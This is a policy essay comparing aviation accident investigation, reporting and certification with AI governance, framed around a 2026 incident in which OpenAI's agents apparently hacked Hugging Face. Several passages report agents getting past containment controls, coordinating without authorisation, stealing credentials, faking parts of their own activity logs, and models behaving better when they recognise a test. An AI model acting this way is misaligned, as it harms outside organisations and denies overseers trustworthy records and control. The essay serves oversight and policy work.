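OpenAI led the investigation into its own failure. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and invited METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

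OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and corrected them. Under the terms METR (2026) describes, OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR said the removals included nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

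The inquiry could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June or resumed testing on 7 July. An aviation investigator would treat those decisions as part of the accident. The NTSB, for example, listed the FAA's slowness to act among the causes of the Flight 514 crash. The OpenAI inquiry's terms are closer to those of Iran's investigation of Flight PS752, which described the missile crew's errors but left the conduct of the air defence unit to military courts.

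OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in, because no law required it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. This is a fair criticism of the terms they worked under, which they could not have changed without risking their access.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation too. It can compel answers that METR could not, but it is meant to establish whether OpenAI broke the law, a question that Annex 13 keeps separate from the search for causes. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

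### Who held the evidence

OpenAI had the models, the training data, the transcripts of the agents' actions and the staff who had made the decisions. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, so outsiders could check parts of OpenAI's account against an independent source. In Anthropic's cases, the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic held nearly all the evidence.

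After a plane crash, the state in charge must guard the wreckage and give its investigators access to it. OpenAI sensibly encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it, but nobody outside the company had a legal right to examine it.

METR published a proposal on 28 July for what independent researchers would need to explain such behaviour. Under the proposal, they should be able to run the models involved to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests retraining the model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also recommends a quicker initial inquiry to establish the basic facts, similar to aviation's 30-day preliminary report.

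The proposal focuses on why a model misbehaved, which suits METR's expertise. An investigation of the July incident would also need the records of who saw each alert, what they concluded and who decided to carry on. The NTSB routinely asks such questions about airlines and air traffic controllers.

### Who could order changes, and who checks them

No American regulator can issue anything like an airworthiness directive for an AI model. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but not order a developer to stop a test or correct a fault. In June, President Donald Trump signed an order creating a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind the break-in,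 so an examination before release would not have covered it.

OpenAI ordered the changes itself. It began shutting down the hacking test on 19 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. In its August report, the company promised stronger isolation, more monitoring and a new protocol for misbehaving models. The protocol will specify who may pause a test and which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past controls and unauthorised coordination between agents. These measures directly address the failures of 27 June and 5 July if staff follow them under pressure.

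Two bodies within OpenAI's own organisation review the work. The Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's safety leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A board committee can be stricter than the managers it oversees, but it does not publish a list of promises and mark which ones the company has kept. The NTSB did this for the FAA in September, when it called 11 of the FAA's answers unacceptable.

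SB 53 could provide an outside check, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. If OpenAI put its new protocol, which is now voluntary, into that framework, it would be legally required to follow it. OpenAI could still weaken the protocol later, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

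California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September that created a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to the commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. In 2024 he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July incident. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but regular audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask about the alerts in June.

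### Proposals for better reporting

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to require monitoring for "potential serious incidents" while models are being trained and tested. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections to keep models from bypassing a developer's internal controls.

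The request would close the most obvious gap, because it covers tests and does not depend on injury. But a developer that monitors for incidents could detect one, as OpenAI did on 27 June, and still tell nobody. The definition also focuses on other organisations, so it might not cover agents that take over a developer's own systems, as they did on 26 June. A better definition would include any case where a model gets past a control meant to contain it, whether or not it reaches anyone else.

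*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that the companies whose engineering failed have written much of the response, and that large developers can afford compliance costs that smaller competitors cannot. The companies' interest is a good reason to read their drafts closely, but it does not show that a reporting duty is a bad idea. As for compliance costs, SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

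In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. They argue that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports. On that view, the July incident exposed a serious fault in the law, which failed to collect evidence about the kind of event lawmakers most needed to understand.

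Senator Edward Markey has proposed a board to investigate AI incidents, with a channel for anonymous reports of near misses. A bipartisan bill would also create a review board. Either board could investigate causes without enforcing rules, as the NTSB does. It would need a legal right of access to transcripts, models and staff, or it would have to negotiate access, as METR did. It should also publish its recommendations and the developers' responses, because the NTSB's influence over the FAA depends largely on a public record of this kind.

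The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, offers an alternative to reporting laws with an exchange called SAFE. An exchange between companies can spread a warning faster than a law can. In 1974 United told its own pilots about the trap in the approach to Dulles but had no way to tell TWA's. Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI had gone public, which suggests that developers act on each other's warnings. However, companies with the most to hide will be the least likely to report to an exchange that depends on goodwill.

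### Should a company get immunity for reporting?

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because doing so can spare them a penalty. If AI developers got the same protection, they could use reporting to escape the consequences of skimping on containment. A pilot gains nothing by misreading a chart and may die as a result, but a developer that skimps on containment saves time and money, while another company may bear the damage.

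The objection is sound for cases like the Hugging Face break-in. The aviation system would not have protected OpenAI there either, because NASA's programme gives no protection for accidents or crimes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate federal computer crime law. Criminal intent would be hard to show because nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but an intrusion that damages an outsider is still a poor case for leniency.

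The events of May and June are better candidates. They did little harm outside OpenAI, and a prompt report might have led someone to question the decision to continue. In such cases, a developer probably worries less about fines than about lawsuits, bad publicity and lost trade secrets. Confidentiality would reduce much of that worry, and SB 53 already keeps reports confidential without waiving any penalty. Lawmakers could therefore extend the reporting duty to near misses and keep those reports confidential, while leaving developers fully liable for harm to others.

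A ban on using reports as evidence would be riskier for AI than for aviation. The FAA gives up little when it agrees not to use a pilot's report, because it often has radar data on the same flight. An AI regulator has no equivalent of radar and gets most of its evidence from the developer. If the ban covered everything the regulator learned through a report, a company could keep evidence of its worst failures from being used against it by reporting them first. The ban should cover only the report itself and leave the underlying logs available to investigators and courts.

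Individual employees have a much stronger claim to protection. The people who judged on 27 June that the test could continue were, like pilots or controllers, deciding quickly with incomplete information. If they later doubted that decision, they would need a safe way to say so. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that SB 53 protects only employees in critical safety roles, and only when they report a narrow range of severe dangers. The law excludes freelancers, temporary workers and thousands of other staff. Europe's "just culture" rules for aviation, by contrast, protect staff in general, except in cases of serious misconduct.

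## What carries over to AI and what does not

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI led the investigation, chose the remedies and kept the follow-up in-house. In aviation, separate bodies do these jobs, with powers set out in law. The table compares the main features of the aviation system with what exists for AI at the end of 2026.

| Feature | Aviation | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
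| Agreed definitions | Most states share Annex 13's | Each law has its own, and officials said California's did not cover the July break-in | Yes, if they cover failed controls as well as harm |
| Recorded evidence | Flight recorders and guarded wreckage | Developers hold the logs and decide who sees them | Yes, with a legal duty to keep logs |
| Separate investigator | The NTSB and its counterparts | None for frontier models | Yes |
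| Protected reporting | NASA accepts reports from anyone in aviation | California protects a few employees | Yes for staff, less so for companies |
| Binding orders | Airworthiness directives and groundings | No US regulator can issue them | Only for models that developers host |
| Certification before use | Aircraft designs, airlines and pilots all need it | A US framework for examining some models before release | More for companies' procedures than for models |
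| Audits backed by market access | The US and EU restrict airlines from poorly regulated countries | None | Only if the leading AI powers take part |

Certification is the hardest feature of aviation safety to copy for AI because it requires someone to predict how a system will behave, while most of the other features deal with failures that have already happened.

### Defining an incident

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. The database's cases include a patrol robot that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that told users with eating disorders to diet. General-purpose models may also show new abilities after release and so cause kinds of incident that nobody had listed, according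 to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

A single definition of harm that covered every use of AI would be vague or extremely long. A regulator could instead ask whether a control had failed. A model that leaves its test environment, uses a password nobody gave it or switches off a monitor has got past a control, whatever its task was. Aviation's definition of an incident is similarly broad, since it includes events that could have affected safety but hurt nobody. Existing regulators could continue to handle harms specific to their fields, such as a wrong diagnosis in medicine.

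Computer security offers a precedent. Software runs in as many settings as AI does, yet the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier that every industry can use. The system had 141,076 entries by 2020.

### Evidence and investigators

People investigating AI incidents could have better evidence than crash investigators. A developer can record everything an agent does, copy the record perfectly and run the same model again, whereas engineers at Farnborough had to submerge another Comet in a water tank to reproduce the failure. A rerun may turn out differently because a model's output is usually partly random, but investigators can repeat it thousands of times and count how often the behaviour recurs.

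At present they can do so only if the developer agrees. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy at AI companies makes it hard to check safety claims or establish liability after harm. They propose standard safety documentation, based partly on the rules for aviation software. Flight recorders are useful because airlines must carry them before anything goes wrong. A developer would likewise have to keep its agents' logs from the start, somewhere the agents could not alter them.

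Such logs may contain customers' private conversations, a privacy problem that cockpit recorders mostly avoid because they record employees at work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of communications. A law could reduce the intrusion by keeping the logs sealed unless an investigator opened an inquiry.

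The case for a separate investigator is strong, partly because it could start work before people agree on what a safe model is. The NTSB already investigates some AI failures. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) mentions the agency's inquiries into crashes of partly automated Teslas and an Uber self-driving test car. Frontier models lack such an investigator mainly because they are not vehicles, which is a poor reason to leave them out.

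### Reporting without punishment

Chatzipanagiotis, whose work Ansari cites, wants AI to follow aviation in separating incident reports from questions of liability and in using independent investigators. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, European aviation law prohibits using information that investigators collect after a major accident to punish anyone or to support a legal claim. A similar rule for AI should still leave the developer's logs available to courts.

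A confidential channel for staff is easier to set up. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed one database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns and another for problems between people and AI systems. But setting up a database does not ensure that people will use it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on Sidney Dekker, a pilot and safety researcher, who argues that people share what they know when they feel safe and when the listener can act on it. The paper also notes that Boeing's culture encouraged unsafe design choices despite the industry's emphasis on safety.

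Anonymity is also harder to protect at AI developers. Perhaps only a few dozen people know about a fault in an unreleased model, so their managers could guess who reported it, whereas NASA receives so many reports that each reporter is harder to identify. A reporting channel for AI would therefore need a firm ban on retaliation as well as anonymity, and whoever ran it might have to combine reports from several companies before publishing anything.

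### Orders to stop or repair

A safety order could take effect faster in AI than in aviation. After a DC-10 lost its door over Windsor, mechanics had to modify each aircraft, and the factory's records for one plane were wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it for every user at once.

That is not possible once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, but none is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. People can also remove an open model's built-in restrictions by retraining it. A regulator would therefore have to act before the weights were published, when there is the least evidence of harm.

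### Certification before use

Will Hunt studied the use of AI in aviation for a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He explained in Fortune (2020) that aircraft certification assumes engineers can analyse every possible input and output. But many AI models respond differently to tiny changes in their input, so engineers would have a nearly infinite number of results to consider.

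One of his examples was NATS, which runs British air traffic control. It wanted AI to tell controllers at Heathrow when an aircraft had cleared the runway. This is a narrow, repetitive task, but there was no rule for what the system had to achieve, so NATS had to build its safety argument from scratch. Certifying a model that writes software, answers medical questions and controls other programs would be much harder.

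IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants regulators to hold AI in aviation to the same standard as any other system, and wants pilots to be able to override it. These demands are reasonable for an airliner, because AI that doesn't meet them can be left out. But they don't give regulators a way to show that a general-purpose model meets the standard.

Certifying the developer may be more realistic. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends emphasising aspects of governance that stay relevant, such as staff training, and revising the technical tests as AI changes. Aviation regulators certify airlines as well as aircraft. An AI certificate could require a developer to name who is allowed to stop a test, keep proper logs and respond to alerts within a set time, all of which would have mattered at OpenAI in June 2026.

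Cihon and colleagues warn that a company may display a certificate without putting its requirements into practice. A company may also follow every procedure and still build something dangerous. For example, FAA staff found no breach of the rules in how Boeing had certified MCAS.

### Why airliners are reliable

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers assess dangerous technologies, gives a deeper reason to doubt that AI can copy aviation. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), which is about nuclear reactors, he argues that regulators' ability to certify safe airliners doesn't mean they can certify safe reactors.

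The FAA expects a critical system on an airliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing a single system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test smaller parts and install more of them than the aircraft needs. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

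Failures are often connected. Birds fly in flocks, so both engines may hit them at once, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. The tests are also uncertain. Engineers use a cannon to fire freshly killed birds into a running engine, and experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Such doubts hardly matter for most machines, but a small error can invalidate a claim that a system fails only once in a billion hours. Downer concludes that nobody should be able to predict this level of reliability from tests and calculations.

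Yet airliners have usually proved as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer argues that this is because the FAA in practice relies on the record of earlier aircraft. It checks that the changes in a new design will do no harm, then expects the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones. Airlines fly so many nearly identical aircraft that they can measure even rare failures. Investigators study those failures, manufacturers correct the design, and the lessons stay useful because the next design is much the same. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials both promised to save fuel, manufacturers adopted them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

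Concorde departed from this pattern. The supersonic airliner needed a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusual landing angle. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash. If ordinary airliners of the time had one fatal crash per 2 million flights, the chance of a fatal crash during 50,000 flights would have been only 2.5%. A single crash can't establish a rate, but it fits Downer's view that Concorde was much less reliable than conventional aircraft.

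Reactors are in a worse position. The world had about 400 in 2011, of many designs, and builders adapted even similar ones to their sites. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those plants were from others. If plants differ that much, one plant's good record is also poor evidence about the next. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or one every seven or eight years for 400 reactors. He thinks anyone who wanted airliner reliability from a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. His later book, *Rational Accidents*, argues more broadly that even rigorous tests of complex technologies can miss errors.

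Frontier AI shares one of aviation's advantages, because developers and users run the leading models often enough to expose rare failures, such as the intrusions Anthropic found in July. But developers replace models quickly, and a correction they train into one model may not carry over to the next. Armed forces also don't try out each new model for decades before its public release.

Downer's argument gives strong reason to doubt any promise that a new model will almost never fail. It is a much weaker objection to investigating and reporting failures, because a regulator who can't predict failures has more need to hear about them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* similarly argues for incident reports as a way to discover new risks after release.

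Developers could also keep the same test environments, access controls and monitors from one model to the next. These are ordinary software, so a fix made after one model escapes can help contain later ones. That would allow some of the gradual learning Downer describes, though a more capable model may get past controls that contained its predecessor.

Downer advises planning for reactor accidents instead of treating them as too unlikely to consider. He mentions better evacuation plans and questions building several reactors on one site, where one failure can endanger the others. AI developers could similarly limit what an agent can access, so that the failure of one control does not expose the whole company or its customers.

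A comparison can therefore be useful even where a policy does not transfer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and finds that many draw cautionary lessons from the differences between the two.

### Models that change and recognise tests

A model's abilities can also change after approval, without retraining. Users can let it use more computing power on each answer or connect it to tools and a long-term memory. In one of Ansari's examples, a capability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model used more computing power per answer. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would fall below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

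Aviation regulators already review changes to certified designs, though aircraft change more slowly than AI systems. An AI regulator could likewise require new tests when a developer adds tools or permissions to a model, as well as when it trains a new one. But as with the 737 MAX, testing each change separately might miss the combined effect of several changes.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. If it does, more hours of testing would only confirm how the model behaves in tests. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI faked parts of their own activity logs, so the logs may need checking too.

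Airlines supplement certification by examining data from ordinary flights, and developers can do the same with data from everyday use of their models. Investigators can then compare a model's account with records it could not access, as they could with Hugging Face's log of the break-in. These checks would not detect a model that behaved well until a rare opportunity arose, and uneventful flights are not a good parallel for that danger. The strongest protection would be to withhold permissions that would let the model cause serious damage, however well it had behaved.

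Developers can also tune their models to do well on published tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which companies compete on test scores. Keeping the test questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The simulation simplifies the market, so this result justifies examining private tests carefully but doesn't prove that they fail.

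### Deliberate misuse

Aviation's safety system deals mainly with mistakes. Pilots, mechanics and airlines all want the aircraft to land safely, but someone who uses an AI model to attack a company wants to cause harm. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers adapt to new safeguards, and they could learn what to try from a detailed public report.

The two problems need different channels, and aviation already separates them, since NASA does not protect reports of crimes. Safety investigators can still study a deliberate act, because someone has to find out which protections failed. The inquiry into Flight PS752 examined both why Iran had left its airspace open and how the missile crew came to fire.

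The CVE system publicly lists software flaws, even though criminals can read the list, because users need to know what to fix. AI investigators could delay publishing the details until developers had fixed a weakness. The delay would help less with open models, since old copies would remain vulnerable.

### Secrecy and military rivalry

AI developers keep their training methods secret from competitors and may use powerful models internally, where regulators can't see them. Aircraft manufacturers have trade secrets too, but they show their designs to regulators, and investigators can explain a crash without publishing enough for a rival to copy the aircraft. Kierans and colleagues think liability also encourages openness, because a company that may have to defend itself in court has a reason to document its precautions. But the company may also have a reason not to write down its doubts, so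 the law would have to specify which records to keep.

Military secrecy is harder to overcome. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws often exempt defence and national security. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems sold exclusively for those purposes. Governments often do not publish their military rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

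The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and civil flying still became very safe. An AI treaty could likewise begin with civilian systems. But the PS752 shootdown and the Washington collision happened where military and civil aviation overlapped, and the overlap is larger in AI because a bank and an army can use the same model.

Great powers also have more reason to cooperate on aviation than on AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that their interests largely coincide in aviation but diverge on AI, where one country may see inspections as a chance to study a rival's best companies. The paper proposes leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, so that foreign officials learn fewer secrets. This protects companies but requires other governments to trust the regulator.

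### Disasters too large to learn from

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one, however terrible, left the industry and the public able to respond. After the DC-10 crash near Paris, the FAA ordered a better cargo door lock. Dozens of leading AI scientists have signed a statement, cited by Trager and colleagues, that includes extinction among the risks of AI. If a disaster near that scale is possible, people need to find the faults that could cause it before it happens.

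Modern aviation also learns from incidents that stop short of a crash. CAST's team on runway collisions worked mainly from such incidents, and an AI regulator could likewise study cases where AI systems escape test environments, try to deceive monitors or steal credentials.

Near-miss reporting would prevent serious AI failures only if milder ones came first and somebody acted on them. To avoid repeating the FAA's failure in Washington, governments would need to decide in advance which events must stop a test or a release. Some dangers may give no warning, and for those, near-miss reports cannot replace limits on what developers may build or connect to the outside world.

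### Do AI companies profit from safety?

Downer writes that aircraft manufacturers put off useful inventions partly because a reputation for unreliability can be commercially disastrous. Hunt writes in Fortune that air traffic control companies, Boeing and Airbus were similarly cautious about AI. They knew that new rules were coming, and most were reluctant to invest heavily in products that might not comply, which is nearly the opposite of a race to cut safety.

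Hunt concluded that good rules could speed up innovation. His evidence comes from an industry that already needed a regulator's approval, so it can't show that companies would be equally patient without that requirement. An AI developer that can release a model without a certificate may lose customers by waiting. Even in aviation, commercial pressure sometimes works against safety. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS.

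Customers also find it harder to punish an unsafe AI company. Plane crashes are widely reported, but Dave and colleagues say buyers can't directly assess AI capability and so rely on test scores. The testers may have a conflict of interest if the developers pay them. And some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, as it did on Hugging Face in July.

AI companies have some commercial interest in safety. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts wants one that won't steal passwords, and a public disaster could bring lawsuits or a ban. But in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. If customers rewarded caution enough, the first three could slow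 down without asking their rivals to join them.

Public incident records and independent audits could strengthen companies' incentive to make AI safer by showing buyers which companies had poor safety records. They would do little for people who are harmed but aren't customers, so liability and binding rules would still be necessary.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO and similar bodies for shipping and combating money laundering. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, much as the FAA grades foreign aviation regulators. To pass, a country would need to adopt the international standards and show it could enforce them.

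In one version, the country would have to license the development and release of models above a computing threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The paper's example thresholds, which would need updating, are 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could stop selling them chips.

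Suppose Country A joins and its parliament passes the licensing law. A company there applies to train a large model, describing its data, methods and hardware in advance. The company or an outside tester evaluates the risks, and A's regulator confirms that the training ran on the declared machines. The international organisation audits the regulator and certifies A. A's companies can then sell to other certified countries and buy chips from them.

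Country B lets a company train a similar model without a licence, and its regulator has no power to intervene. The organisation refuses to certify B. Country A must block B's AI products, including goods whose supply chains use B's models, and stop exporting chips to B if the agreement requires it. B's company loses foreign customers and may struggle to expand. B can pass a law and build up its regulator, or ask the organisation to monitor the company, although B would still have to impose any penalties itself.

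A may be tempted to keep buying B's cheaper software, but under the stronger version of the proposal, A would lose its own certificate if it did. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here the punishment would follow unless they acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are more likely to achieve their aims.

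The plan would work best if B were small and depended on imported chips. If B were a major power with its own chips and a large home market, the trade limits might hurt A as much as B. The paper acknowledges that if one key market left, others might follow and weaken or end the agreement. Rivals could also suspect that the standards were meant to preserve the leaders' advantage. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War, reportedly for that reason.

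Trade limits are easier to enforce in aviation because an airliner has to land somewhere, and officials can see where it is registered. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a foreign AI model to design a car, and people in the importing country could download the model if its developer published it. Trade limits could still affect chips, paid online services and large corporate contracts, which are easier to trace.

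The evidence from aviation supports a modest version of the plan. Audits seem to change what regulators do, but nobody has shown how much they reduce crashes. The audits also depend on thousands of detailed standards, and AI has no comparable list. Certifying countries against vague rules would make it easy for politics to influence the results.

### The calls of 2026 and the powers of ICAO

On 21 September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI models. The two countries urged UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They also asked for testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Canada, Germany,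 Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the endorsers, but not the United States or China.

Two months later, at a conference in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight, according to Digi24. It names the rivalry between the United States and China as an obstacle. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports that in September President Trump had brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

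These are requests to begin negotiating, whereas ICAO already has a treaty, a procedure for adopting standards and compulsory audits. The UN's plans for AI have been more modest. According to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, its advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office in 2024. The panel now exists and published its first brief on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call.

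An AI body with only ICAO's powers would disappoint many of its supporters. ICAO could not take over the PS752 investigation or make Iran release the evidence that Canada wanted. To verify what happened inside a company's data centre, an AI body would need more authority than governments have given ICAO in eighty years.

The parts of ICAO's work that need less authority could come sooner. A group of willing countries could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, warn each other about new dangers and publish where their rules differ. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. They note that the organisation that manages internet domain names was set up without a treaty. Audits would have to wait until more countries had an AI regulator to audit. In aviation, the United States had already been regulating for eighteen years when it signed the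 Chicago Convention.
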